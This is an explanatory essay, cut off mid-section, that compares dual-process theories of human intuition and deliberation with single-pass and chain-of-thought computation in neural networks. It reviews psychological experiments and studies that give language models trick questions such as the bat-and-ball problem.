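# Fast and slow thinking in people and in neural networks: how far the comparison holds

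## Two kinds of human thinking and two ways a network computes

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that human thinking is of two kinds. Intuition, also known as Type 1 processing or "System 1", runs automatically once triggered and makes little demand on working memory, the small store in which a person keeps information active while using it. Deliberation (Type 2 processing, "System 2") takes effort and working memory, and it can handle hypothetical cases. Psychologists have developed these theories since the 1970s, largely to explain why intelligent people keep making the same mistakes in reasoning. Many AI researchers have since borrowed the vocabulary for artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. They liken a single quick run of a network to intuition, and a long, repeated computation to deliberation. Whether the comparison holds depends on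 the details of the psychological theories and on how a network computes.

### Two problems that mislead people

Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the price of the bat is $1 more than that of the ball. What is the price of the ball? The answer that first occurs to nearly everybody is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Any student can do this arithmetic, yet 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave the wrong answer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2002) gave these figures, which he got from the decision researcher Shane Frederick, in his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*. He says 10 cents is tempting because $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right price for a ball.

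Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gave several reasons to think that these students had not just miscalculated. Nearly everyone who missed 5 cents wrote 10, whereas careless arithmetic would have produced a variety of wrong answers. On the answer sheets he often found a 10 crossed out beside a 5, but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because the wrong answer had tempted them too. People also do far better on a puzzle with the same structure but no tempting wrong answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. (The bagel costs 12.) The crossed-out tens are the most direct evidence, though they show the order of thoughts only in people who reached the right answer.

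A conflict item is a test question like this one, whose tempting answer differs from the correct one. Frederick combined it with two others to make a three-question test. In one, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people must work out how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is 5 minutes, not 100. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and people must work out when it covered half the lake. The correct answer is day 47, not day 24. Of 3,428 people who took the test, most of them undergraduates, 33 percent got all three wrong and 17 percent got all three right.

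Conflict items need not involve numbers. One example has the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although that conclusion is true. If the only addictive things were certain expensive cigarettes, and other cigarettes were cheap, both premises would hold and the conclusion would be false. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people do not believe.

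Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students four arguments each, set in short passages that read like newspaper reports. They told the students to take everything in the passage as true and to accept a conclusion only if it necessarily followed. When the conclusion was believable, the students accepted 92 percent of the valid arguments and 92 percent of the invalid ones, the type to which the cigarette argument belongs. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted 46 percent of the valid arguments and 8 percent of the invalid ones. The sample was small, and the pooled figures from the paper's three experiments are a little less stark (71 percent for the believable but invalid type), but the pattern is the same. Belief mattered a great deal, but logic did too, since the students accepted more valid than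 invalid arguments when the conclusions were unbelievable.

### The standard theory

The term "dual process" entered the psychology of reasoning with a 1975 paper by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans, according to *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008). Wason had invented a task with four cards, showing A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Only an A without a 3 could break the rule, so the right cards are A and 7. About one person in ten picks them. Most pick A alone, or A and 3, the cards that the rule mentions. Wason and Evans were struck that participants showed no awareness of having matched cards to the words of the rule. They justified their choices by citing the instructions,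 as if they had been trying to prove the rule true or false. Wason and Evans concluded that people had chosen unconsciously and then used conscious reasoning to justify the choice.

Meanwhile, Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky were studying how people judge probability. They attributed the errors they found to heuristics, shortcuts that usually give a good answer with little effort but fail in predictable cases. A heuristic often replaces a question with an easier one. For example, people may judge how typical a person looks of a profession instead of how probable it is that she belongs to it. In 1999 the psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced the neutral labels System 1 and System 2 for the many pairs of terms then in use (heuristic and analytic, associative and rule-based, and a dozen others). Kahneman's best-seller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) brought those labels to the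 general public.

Kahneman and Evans both came to hold that the two kinds of thinking work in sequence. Intuition supplies a default answer, which deliberation then either lets stand or inhibits and replaces. Evans calls theories of this kind default-interventionist and contrasts them with parallel-competitive theories, such as Steven Sloman's (1996), in which both processes start together and compete when their answers conflict. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, object to the parallel version because intuition is much faster, so its answer would have to wait for deliberation to finish, and because working memory is too limited for deliberation to run alongside everything a person does.

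The bat-and-ball problem fits the sequential version closely. Ten cents comes to mind on its own. To check it, a person must hold it in mind, add a dollar to get the price of the bat, add the two prices and compare the sum with $1.10. People usually skip this check. Kahneman describes the monitoring as normally quite lax, and takes the high error rate on such an easy problem as a measure of how lax it is. What prompts a check is less clear. Surprise does, and so does a question that brings no answer to mind. Evans and Stanovich add that a feeling of rightness also matters, since people who are confident in their first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

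In *Of 2 Minds*, an extract from his 2011 book, Kahneman encourages readers to picture the two systems as two people, one hasty and one lazy, but then warns them not to take the picture literally. He writes that a sentence such as "System 2 calculates products" is "a description, not an explanation". It is shorthand for several facts about mental arithmetic: it is voluntary and effortful, it widens the pupils, and people shouldn't attempt it while turning left through traffic. Likewise, calling a computer's slower mode of operation its System 2 at best describes that mode without explaining it.

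### What defines the two kinds, and what only goes along with them

As lists of the differences between intuition and deliberation grew longer, critics pointed out that the listed features do not always occur together. For example, some deliberation is fast and some hunches are conscious. Evans and Stanovich accept this but reply that most of the features were never essential. They distinguish a few defining features from a larger number of typical correlates, which are common but depend on particular conditions.

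| | Intuition | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| **Defining** | Autonomous: runs once triggered | Hypothetical thinking, mental simulation |
| | Does not require working memory | Requires working memory |
| **Typical correlates** | Fast | Slow |
| | High capacity, parallel | Limited capacity, serial |
| | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| | Biased answers | Normatively correct answers |
| | Independent of cognitive ability | Correlated with cognitive ability |

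An autonomous process needs no decision to start it and no attention to keep it going. Someone who reads English cannot look at an English billboard without reading the words. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, fins make one of two equal lines look longer, and a viewer who measures the lines and learns that they are equal still sees one as longer. Evans and Stanovich count many different processes as autonomous, including emotional reactions, conditioned associations and skills that practice has made automatic. For that reason they have dropped the phrase "System 1", which suggests a single system. They regard deliberation as more unified because it draws on one general-purpose working memory.

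Any calculation too big to know by heart uses working memory. To multiply 17 by 24, a person might take 17 × 20 = 340, remember the 340 while working out 17 × 4 = 68, and add the two to reach 408. If the same person also has to remember a string of digits, they will lose track of the calculation. Psychologists load working memory with a second task like this, or allow very little time, and see which answers get worse. In experiments that Evans and Stanovich review, load and time pressure made people less logical and more swayed by belief on arguments like the one about cigarettes. If the extra task had only made everything harder, people would have guessed more, and belief would have swayed them less.

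Hypothetical thinking requires what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition apart from what one takes to be true. To find the flaw in the cigarette argument, a person has to imagine a world where every addictive thing is a cigarette and draw consequences from that without believing it. Checking the bat-and-ball answer is a simpler case, in which a person supposes that the ball cost 10 cents and works out what follows.

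Neither speed nor bias defines the two kinds of thinking. A person can deliberate quickly and casually or slowly and carefully. Evans and Stanovich describe the belief that intuition produces the errors and deliberation the right answers as a persistent fallacy. Intuition is reliable where long practice has tuned it to useful cues, which is how a chess master sees a strong move at a glance, and deliberation can go wrong. Intuition tends to give wrong answers and deliberation right ones mainly in laboratory problems designed so that past experience misleads people. Some opponents of the theory hold that fast and slow thinking differ only in degree, but Evans and Stanovich give the most careful statement of the standard view, and it is definite enough to use in comparing people with machines.

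### How a neural network computes

An artificial neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of arithmetic operations. The result depends on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers by which it multiplies the values passing through it. A large language model has billions of weights. A training program sets them by running the network on examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed.

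A neural network computes in layers. In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies a list of numbers h by a table of weights W, applies a fixed nonlinear function f, and passes the result f(Wh) to the next layer, which has its own weights. One run of an input through all the layers is called a forward pass. In the standard design the number of layers is fixed, so a network with 80 layers performs the same 80 steps in sequence whether the question is easy or hard.

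A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each forward pass gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the network picks one token, usually among the more probable, adds it to the end of the text and runs another pass on the longer text. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 passes, and only the text changes between them, while the weights stay the same.

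If a model must answer a question like the bat-and-ball problem with a bare number, it has to compute the number of cents in the fixed run of layers that produces that token. If it can work through the problem first, it can write that the ball costs x and the bat x + 1.00, then that 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, then that 2x = 0.10, and then the answer. This intermediate reasoning text is called a chain of thought. Each line becomes input to the passes that follow, so the model gets more total computation and a place to keep partial results.

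A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. On a hard problem, the chain can run to many thousands of tokens.

A network can also compute in repeated steps without writing anything down. In recurrent computation, it applies the same weights over and over to its own earlier state. Each round computes s(t+1) = f(s(t), x), where x is the input, s(t) is the list of numbers that makes up the state after t rounds, and f uses the same weights every time. Ten rounds make the computation ten times as deep as one round without adding any weights, and the number of rounds can vary with the input. A model that writes a chain of thought also reuses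 its weights, once per token, but its loop runs through words that a person can read, while a recurrent network's loop runs through numbers inside the machine.

A network can compute an answer in a single pass of fixed length or in a repeated computation of variable length. The single pass is fast and uses little compute. The repeated computation is slow and serial and uses more compute, but it often does better on difficult problems. These differences explain why people compare the two with Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. In Evans and Stanovich's scheme, however, speed and serial order are correlates of the two kinds of thinking, not defining features. Finding them in a network therefore doesn't show whether it has anything like working memory or hypothetical thinking.

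### Three strengths of the comparison

People who say that a network "has a System 1" may mean quite different things, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

The weakest claim is that a network contains a behavioural counterpart of human intuition, meaning that it gives similar answers to similar questions, including similar errors. For example, some language models have wrongly answered "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

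A network has a functional counterpart to the two kinds of human thinking if some part or stage of its computation relates to the rest as intuition relates to deliberation in a person. For example, a model might answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem when it must reply at once, answer 5 cents when it may write a chain of thought, and write a longer chain when its first answer is doubtful. Its direct answer would then work as a default and its written reasoning as an intervention. This would be true even if the underlying mechanisms were nothing like those in a human brain.

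The claim of a mechanistic counterpart is that the inner workings of people and networks are alike. There is some evidence about these workings in people. Brain-imaging studies cited by Evans and Stanovich found activity in the anterior cingulate cortex when logic and belief conflicted, and in parts of the right prefrontal cortex when people overrode belief and answered logically. A corresponding finding in a network might be one set of components that becomes active when two answers compete, and another that suppresses the tempting answer. Disabling the second set would then make the network answer 10 cents again in the bat-and-ball problem.

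People often mistakenly use evidence for one of these claims to support another. Similar answers do not establish similar roles, because different processes can produce "10 cents". The bat-and-ball problem is famous and appears many times, along with its wrong answers, in the text used to train language models. A model could therefore be repeating the error from that text. It could also have learned a single habit of splitting sums at the round number, with no second process that might have corrected the answer. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with people. Evans and Stanovich concede to their critics that the conflict between belief and logic in the 1983 experiments is evidence only of two influences on the answers, since one process could be sensitive to both. Their case for two processes rests on further evidence, such as the effects of load and time pressure.

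Having similar roles does not show that two things work in similar ways either. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch each have a part that keeps a steady beat, but studying pendulums teaches little about quartz crystals. A chain of thought may hold partial results, as working memory does, and still differ from it in nearly everything else. For example, a chain of thought does not fade within seconds, and it can hold thousands of items, while a person struggles to hold a handful.

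The absence of a behavioural match also proves less than it seems to. A person who writes 5 cents may have thought of 10 first, and the final answer alone does not show this. Frederick inferred it from introspection, what people told him and the figures they had crossed out. A network that always answers 5 cents might likewise have produced and suppressed a 10 on the way, and finding out would require examining the numbers passed between its layers.

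## Where psychologists disagree about the two kinds of thinking

On the standard theory, people who solve a conflict item think of the tempting answer first and then correct it. Frederick's crossed-out tens fit this order, but they come only from people who happened to write the ten down. When psychologists began to record first answers systematically, they found that many were already correct. Some researchers have since revised the theory, and others argue that there was never good reason to divide thinking in two. A network could therefore resemble the mind as one camp describes it but not as another does.

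### Answers that only deliberation can reach

The psychologist Wim De Neys has made the best-known case against the standard account. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) uses "exclusivity" for the assumption that people can reach some answers by deliberation but not by intuition. He illustrates it with a game in which a player wins a prize for drawing a red marble from either a small tray, with 1 red marble among 10, or a large tray, with 9 red among 100. The small tray gives the better chance, 10 percent against 9, but people often prefer the large one because it holds more red marbles. On the standard account, the intuitive answer is the large tray, and people compare the ratios only if they deliberate.

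Exclusivity is an assumption about conflict items. It allows intuition to be right on other problems, and everyone agrees that an adult knows without effort that 9 is more than 1. De Neys finds the assumption well beyond the study of logic. In research on moral dilemmas, an influential theory holds that people need deliberation to accept killing one person to save five, because their intuition is that the killing is wrong. Researchers who study cooperation disagree about whether the first impulse is selfish or generous, but both sides have assumed that the opposite choice takes deliberation.

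Some evidence supported the assumption that people think of a wrong answer first and then correct it by deliberating. People who give the supposedly deliberate answer tend to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and time pressure or a memory load often makes that answer rarer. But a slow correct answer does not show that a wrong one came first, since a person may have worked on the right answer from the start. The experiments also don't all agree. Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) point to earlier studies in which showing problems more briefly did not make people rely more on their beliefs, and to one in which extra time may have made them do so.

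The effects of limiting deliberation are also small. In one of the largest studies of reasoning errors, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) limited deliberation on a wide range of classic problems, and accuracy fell from 62 to 52 percent. In research on cooperation, a 2019 meta-analysis by David Rand found that limiting deliberation raised the share of generous choices by 3.1 percent on average. These figures may understate the effect of deliberation, because a deadline or a memory load hampers it but does not prevent it entirely. Encouraging deliberation also has little effect. Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)*, note that telling people to stop and think brings only weak gains, and that even very large payments for correct answers help little and sometimes hurt.

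### The two-response test

Comparing average scores cannot reveal whether a particular person changed their mind. For that, psychologists use the two-response test, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011. With the marble trays, a strict version would go like this:

1. The participant sees a grid with a few dots in it and has to memorize the pattern.
2. The two trays appear, and the participant must choose one within a few seconds, before there is time to do much more than read.
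3. The participant picks out the memorized pattern from several grids. The researchers discard the trial if the choice is wrong, because the participant may have neglected the dots to think about the marbles.
4. The trays appear again. The participant can now think for as long as they like before giving a final answer.

The dots occupy working memory and the deadline leaves little time to deliberate, so the first answer should come from intuition. If exclusivity is true, people who finally choose the small tray should have chosen the large one at first. Researchers also include control items without a conflict, such as a large tray with 11 red marbles instead of 9, so that both the number and the proportion of red marbles favour that tray.

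Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, ran four such experiments online, with 419 people in all. In one, they only told participants to give their first hunch. In the other three, they added a deadline, the dots, or both. To set the deadline, they asked 52 other people to read the problems without solving them and click on any answer. These readers took 2.9 seconds on one type of problem and 2.6 on the other, so the deadline was 3 seconds.

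Bago and De Neys used two types of problem. In base-rate problems, a participant might learn that a group contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers and that one member is "strong", and then judge whether that person is more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but an engineer is more likely given the numbers. The other problems were short arguments whose logic could conflict with belief, like the one about cigarettes. In "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers", the conclusion is true but does not follow. The table gives the average results for conflict items over the four experiments.

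| First answer, then final answer | Base-rate problems | Short arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The standard theory can explain people who gave the tempting answer and kept it, and people who gave it first and then corrected themselves. It has difficulty explaining people who were right both times. Among trials that ended with a correct answer, the first answer was also correct in 74.8 percent of those with base-rate problems and 87.6 percent of those with arguments. These are shares of trials, not of people, but individuals were fairly consistent. On average, a participant showed the same pattern on 85 percent of the base-rate conflict items and 74 percent of the arguments. Only about one in seven wrong first answers was corrected on the base-rate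 problems, and about one in nine on the arguments.

The deadline and the dots did not make correct first answers rarer, as they should have if participants had been deliberating a little before giving those answers. On the arguments, participants were right both times in 35 percent of trials with instructions alone and in 50 percent with both constraints.

Guessing is a more serious worry, because each problem offered only two answers. Bago and De Neys point out that people did much better on control items than on conflict items, which pure guessing can't explain. Some first answers could still have been guesses, but the control items put a rough limit on how many. First answers to control items were wrong 8 percent of the time for base-rate problems and 23 percent for arguments. If all of those errors were guesses, about as many guesses should have been right. If people guessed as often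 on conflict items, luck would account for about 8 of the 33 percentage points of correct first answers on base-rate problems, and as many as 23 of the 46 on arguments. The base-rate result is therefore more secure. Participants were also very confident when they were right both times, which is evidence against luck in both tasks.

Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, gave people the bat-and-ball problem under time pressure and cognitive load in seven studies. Many of those who solved it after deliberating had already solved it at the first attempt, and Bago and De Neys suggest that these people deliberate to check an answer they already have. Frederick is not persuaded, and in 2023 he and Andrew Meyer published 59 further studies of the problem. The philosopher Nick Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, reports that Frederick and Meyer accept that some people answer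 correctly without reflection, but dispute how often this happens and how those people do it. In Byrd's research, where participants thought aloud, about 20 to 80 percent of correct answers came without reflection, and the higher figures were for the bat-and-ball problem.

Meyer and Frederick also question whether the wrong answer is intuitive in the textbook sense, since intuition of that kind is supposed to be unconscious. Most people seem to arrive at 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and they often know that they did so. Many people keep to 10 cents even after the experimenters tell them it is wrong, so a failure to stop and check cannot fully explain the error.

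The results also suggest that clever people do well on these problems more because their first answers are right than because they override bad intuitions, which is the standard explanation. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) found that cognitive ability correlated at 0.44 with giving a correct first answer and at 0.22 with correcting a wrong one.

Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018), in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They asked 112 students to judge some arguments by logic and others by whether the conclusion was believable. When logic and believability conflicted, the more able students did worse at judging believability, and the less able students did worse at judging logic. The result for the more able students goes against the idea that belief comes first and logic only later, since logic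 should then hardly interfere with judgments of believability. A second experiment, with 224 people and base-rate problems, gave the same pattern with or without a deadline. Evans, who helped found the standard theory, is a co-author.

### How much a fast correct answer proves

A person who answers correctly within three seconds may not have reasoned their way to the answer. In a base-rate problem, they could notice that one group has 995 members and choose it without any idea of probability. The arguments that Bago and De Neys print also contain a cue. A valid one ends with the same words as its first premise ("All dogs have four legs. Puppies are dogs. Puppies have four legs."), while the invalid one about roses ends with a word from the start of its first premise. A person who noticed this pattern could tell the two apart without following the argument. Byrd raises the same doubt about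 the bat-and-ball problem, where a quick "5 cents" could come from solving the equation or from some heuristic.

Thompson and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which, when arguments were simple, their logic interfered with people's judgments of whether the conclusions were believable. As the arguments became harder, the effect reversed, and belief interfered more with judgments of logic. This would be expected if intuition picks up a few easy patterns but lacks a general ability to reason, or if practice had made people's logic automatic only for simple forms of argument.

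The objection weakens De Neys's case less than it may seem to. Exclusivity is a claim about which answers intuition can produce, so a correct intuitive answer counts against it even if it came from a crude cue. The objection does undermine the stronger idea that intuition contains logic. Similarly, when a language model answers a conflict item correctly in one pass, this shows that one pass can produce the correct answer, but the model may have matched a familiar pattern of words instead of using logic.

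De Neys has further evidence that does not depend on correct answers. People who give the tempting answer usually take longer over a conflict item than over a control item and feel less sure of it, so they may have partly registered the other answer. The question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" has the same effect. Most people say two and overlook that it was Noah. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, 2025) used the two-response test on such questions and found that people who fell for them were less confident than when they answered ordinary questions correctly, even in their hurried first answers. *Fast and slow thinking* (Bago, Frey and colleagues, 2018) reported early signs of conflict in the brain's electrical activity while people solved base-rate problems. Not every study has found this sensitivity to conflict, and lower confidence could simply mean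 that a question sounded odd.

Defenders of exclusivity can always reply that people deliberated a little before the deadline. De Neys answers that the early evidence for exclusivity came from the same methods, and that tighter deadlines and heavier loads typically leave the results unchanged. But he concedes that no experiment of this kind can refute exclusivity outright, because no theory specifies how many seconds or how much load marks the border between intuition and deliberation. He therefore also argues on conceptual grounds that exclusivity would leave people with no way of knowing when to start deliberating. Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage here, because they can fix exactly how much computation goes into an answer.

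The philosopher Aliya Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, accepts the evidence but thinks De Neys has refuted only the strongest form of the assumption. She distinguishes producing an answer from selecting it. Intuition might produce both answers, the large tray and the small one, but nearly always select the large one, while deliberation nearly always selects the small one. She proposes describing answers as more or less likely to be selected by deliberation, and testing those estimates by experiment. The two-response data are compatible with this, since changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by about three to one on the base-rate problems. The ratio was less than two to one on the arguments.

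Other psychologists disagree more widely. The journal printed 34 commentaries with *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*. The title of one describes exclusivity, the idea that some responses can come from only one of the two kinds of thinking, as "exclusively in the past", while another gives the automatic detection of threats as a case where exclusivity holds.

### Two kinds of thinking, or one

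Psychologists disagree about whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind. On the single-process view, they differ only in degree. Magda Osman (2004) argued that the evidence for two systems fits just as well with a single kind of reasoning that varies in how explicit and controlled it is. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer (2011) argued that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, and often the same rules. A baseball player catches a high ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, usually without knowing that he is following a rule. Another person can learn the same rule from a book and apply it on purpose.

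David Melnikoff and John Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, raised a different objection to the theory. Popular accounts sort mental processes by several features at once, such as whether they are conscious, intentional, efficient and controllable. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, and if there are two types of process, nearly all processes should fall into two of the 16. Melnikoff and Bargh argued that psychologists had never shown this and that many processes mix the features. A practised typist, for example, starts on purpose and can stop at will, but gives no thought to the individual keys. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) repeats the point that the features do not always go together, and adds that each "system" seems to cover several processes with different properties.

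Evans and Stanovich had answered earlier versions of these criticisms in 2013. They argued that critics were treating a whole class of theories as one theory, and that their own theory rests on a combination of experiments, tests of individual differences and brain research. Their distinction between defining features and correlates also answers Melnikoff and Bargh's criticism where it concerns the correlates, because a theory that does not require deliberation to be slow or conscious is not contradicted when some deliberation is fast. But the distinction does not defend the popular picture of System 1 and System 2.

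It is harder to answer the single-process view by defining the two kinds of thinking by whether they use working memory, because that use seems to come in degrees. Adding 2 and 2 needs hardly any working memory, multiplying 17 by 24 needs a lot, and adding 17 and 8 lies somewhere between. Evans and Stanovich need a real boundary somewhere in this range, but the single-process view doesn't. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, argued that by the end of it their model looked much like the single-process one they opposed. The philosopher Keith Frankish suggests that deliberation consists of repeated cycles of intuition, which also blurs the boundary.

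In a 2021 review, *On dual- and single-process models of thinking*, De Neys concluded that the evidence then available could not show whether there are one or two kinds of thinking, and that settling the question would add little to our understanding of how thinking works. His objections to exclusivity apply to both sides, because a single-process theorist can also assume that some answers need a lot of deliberation. Dewey notes that after years of such "intractable debates" researchers have turned to asking how people switch from one mode to the other, but she thinks the original question still deserves an answer.

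### Models and brain scans

Recent work on this disagreement uses computer models that predict choices, response times and confidence together. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, told 128 people to choose between options using uncertain evidence, either intuitively or deliberately. The instructions changed how long people took and how conscious their decisions felt, but the same model fitted most participants best in both conditions. The model is a small recurrent network that links the options and the pieces of evidence. Its units excite and inhibit one another until their pattern of activity settles, and a decision takes longer when the network needs more rounds to settle.

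Deliberation improved people's choices in this experiment. Forst and Glöckner also found that response times and confidence matched the model more closely under deliberation than under intuition. This slightly weakens the claim that one mechanism explains both. The experiment used only one decision task, so it leaves open what happens in other kinds of task, such as long division.

*Thinking in Vain* assumes a different mechanism, in which people gather evidence for each option until the total reaches a threshold. More cautious people set a higher threshold. In such models, if each moment adds v to the total on average, the total after t moments is about vt, while the random variation grows only with the square root of t, so thinking longer makes the sign of v clearer. If a person gives the stereotype too much weight, v points toward the wrong answer, and more time mostly makes them surer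 of it.

*Thinking in Vain* (2026) tested this on 151 people with base-rate problems, using language models to measure how strong each stereotype was. For most participants, a single signal that greatly overweighted the stereotype drove choices, confidence and response times. In pooled data from 2,428 people in other experiments, longer thinking did not substantially help the most biased people correct their errors. This casts doubt on the idea that deliberation is an independent check on intuition, at least in highly biased people, though some people may still have such a check. Purcell (2025) compared six models of this general family, including some in which a logical and an erroneous answer race to the threshold. The paper suggests that the same mechanisms may underlie both kinds of thinking.

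Brain imaging has not clearly separated the two kinds of thinking either. *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback control* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis by Gronchi and colleagues of scans taken during dual-process tasks. The meta-analysis identified a network of control regions at the front of the brain, including the anterior cingulate cortex, but the difference between the two kinds remained ambiguous. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi think the two may share circuitry. Evans and Stanovich had cited studies that linked particular regions to conflict and to overriding belief, and the pooled results only partly support those links.

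Shared brain regions do not prove that there is only one kind of thinking, because the same hardware can run different procedures. A language model uses the same weights whether it answers at once or writes a chain of thought first, so the overlap is guaranteed and reveals little about how the two computations are related. Comparing brain scans of intuition and deliberation also requires researchers to first sort people's answers into intuitive and deliberate ones, and they may sort them wrongly. Dewey argues that a 2001 study by Joshua Greene and colleagues made this mistake with moral judgments. If many correct or utilitarian answers are intuitive, such comparisons mix the two kinds of thinking.

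The rival theories would have researchers look for different things in a network.

| Version of the human theory | What a network with a counterpart would have to do |
|---|---|
| Standard theory with exclusivity | Give the tempting answer to conflict items in a single pass, and reach the right answer only with further computation |
| De Neys, without exclusivity | Often give the right answer in a single pass, with traces of both answers inside the network; further computation mostly confirms the first answer |
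| Evans and Stanovich's defining features | Run some computations without any store of partial results, and need such a store for others, including those that work through suppositions |
| Single-process view | Use one mechanism throughout, with answers that change by degrees as the amount of computation grows |
| Melnikoff and Bargh | Nothing as a whole; researchers would have to test speed, control and each other feature separately |

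## Trick questions: where language models err like people

Conflict items, which are questions with a tempting wrong answer, gave researchers a quick way to compare language models with people. Psychologists had collected these questions for decades, along with data on how often people fall for them, and researchers could give the same questions to a model. The best models of 2022 gave the tempting answer even more often than people did. Newer models mostly avoid it, even when they must answer at once, which the standard theory of human thinking would not predict.

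### Cognitive reflection in ten OpenAI models

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and 455 people on Frederick's three puzzles. To guard against remembered answers, they wrote 50 new versions of each puzzle. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40 cents. Each model answered all 150 versions, always choosing the most probable next token so that chance played no part. The researchers sorted the responses into correct answers, tempting errors and other errors.

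The earliest models mostly made errors other than the tempting one. One puzzle described a colony of bats that doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. GPT-1's answer to how long the bats took to fill half the cave was "a lot". The tempting error, here 30 days, became common only as models grew. It made up less than 5 percent of the smaller models' answers, 21 percent for a mid-sized GPT-3, and 70 to 90 percent for the largest GPT-3 models, the davinci family. Apparently a model has to interpret a trick question fairly well before it tends to make the tempting error. The error suddenly became rare in the ChatGPT models.

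| | Correct | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003), told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, told to give the shortest answer without explaining | 88% | 10% | 2% |

GPT-3 replied with a phrase or a sentence, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning in 97 percent of its answers and ChatGPT-4 in 85 percent, which suggests that the newer models had started to deliberate. Adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the question made GPT-3 write out its reasoning too. It then gave the tempting wrong answer much less often, but its other errors increased more than its correct answers did.

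Reese (2023) presented the findings to general readers in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, a title that suits GPT-3 better than ChatGPT. When the researchers forbade written reasoning, ChatGPT-4 still solved 88 percent of the puzzles, and ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. If exclusivity held for these models, meaning that only slow reasoning produced right answers, they should have made the tempting error on most puzzles. ChatGPT-4 instead resembled the able people in two-response tests, whose first answers are often right.

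The researchers also wrote 50 questions that need no arithmetic, modelled on the one about Moses and the Ark. One asks which artist designed the Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid". The church is in Barcelona, so a good answer corrects the question. An earlier version of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), reports that GPT-3 overlooked the mistake in 72 percent of these questions and people did so in 64 percent. ChatGPT-3.5 spotted 74 percent of the mistakes and ChatGPT-4 spotted 88 percent. Because a model might simply not know where the church is, the researchers asked about the location in a fresh conversation and counted the error as a human-like slip only if the model knew the answer.

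### Belief, logic and Wason's cards

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, examined whether belief interferes with logic in models as it does in people. They tested 985 people and five models, including Google's Chinchilla and PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They wrote twelve sets of four arguments. The four arguments in a set concern the same things (reptiles, animals and flowers, for example) and cover every combination of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. To get each model's judgement, the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to "The argument is valid" and "The argument is invalid", after correcting for how probable each sentence was without the argument.

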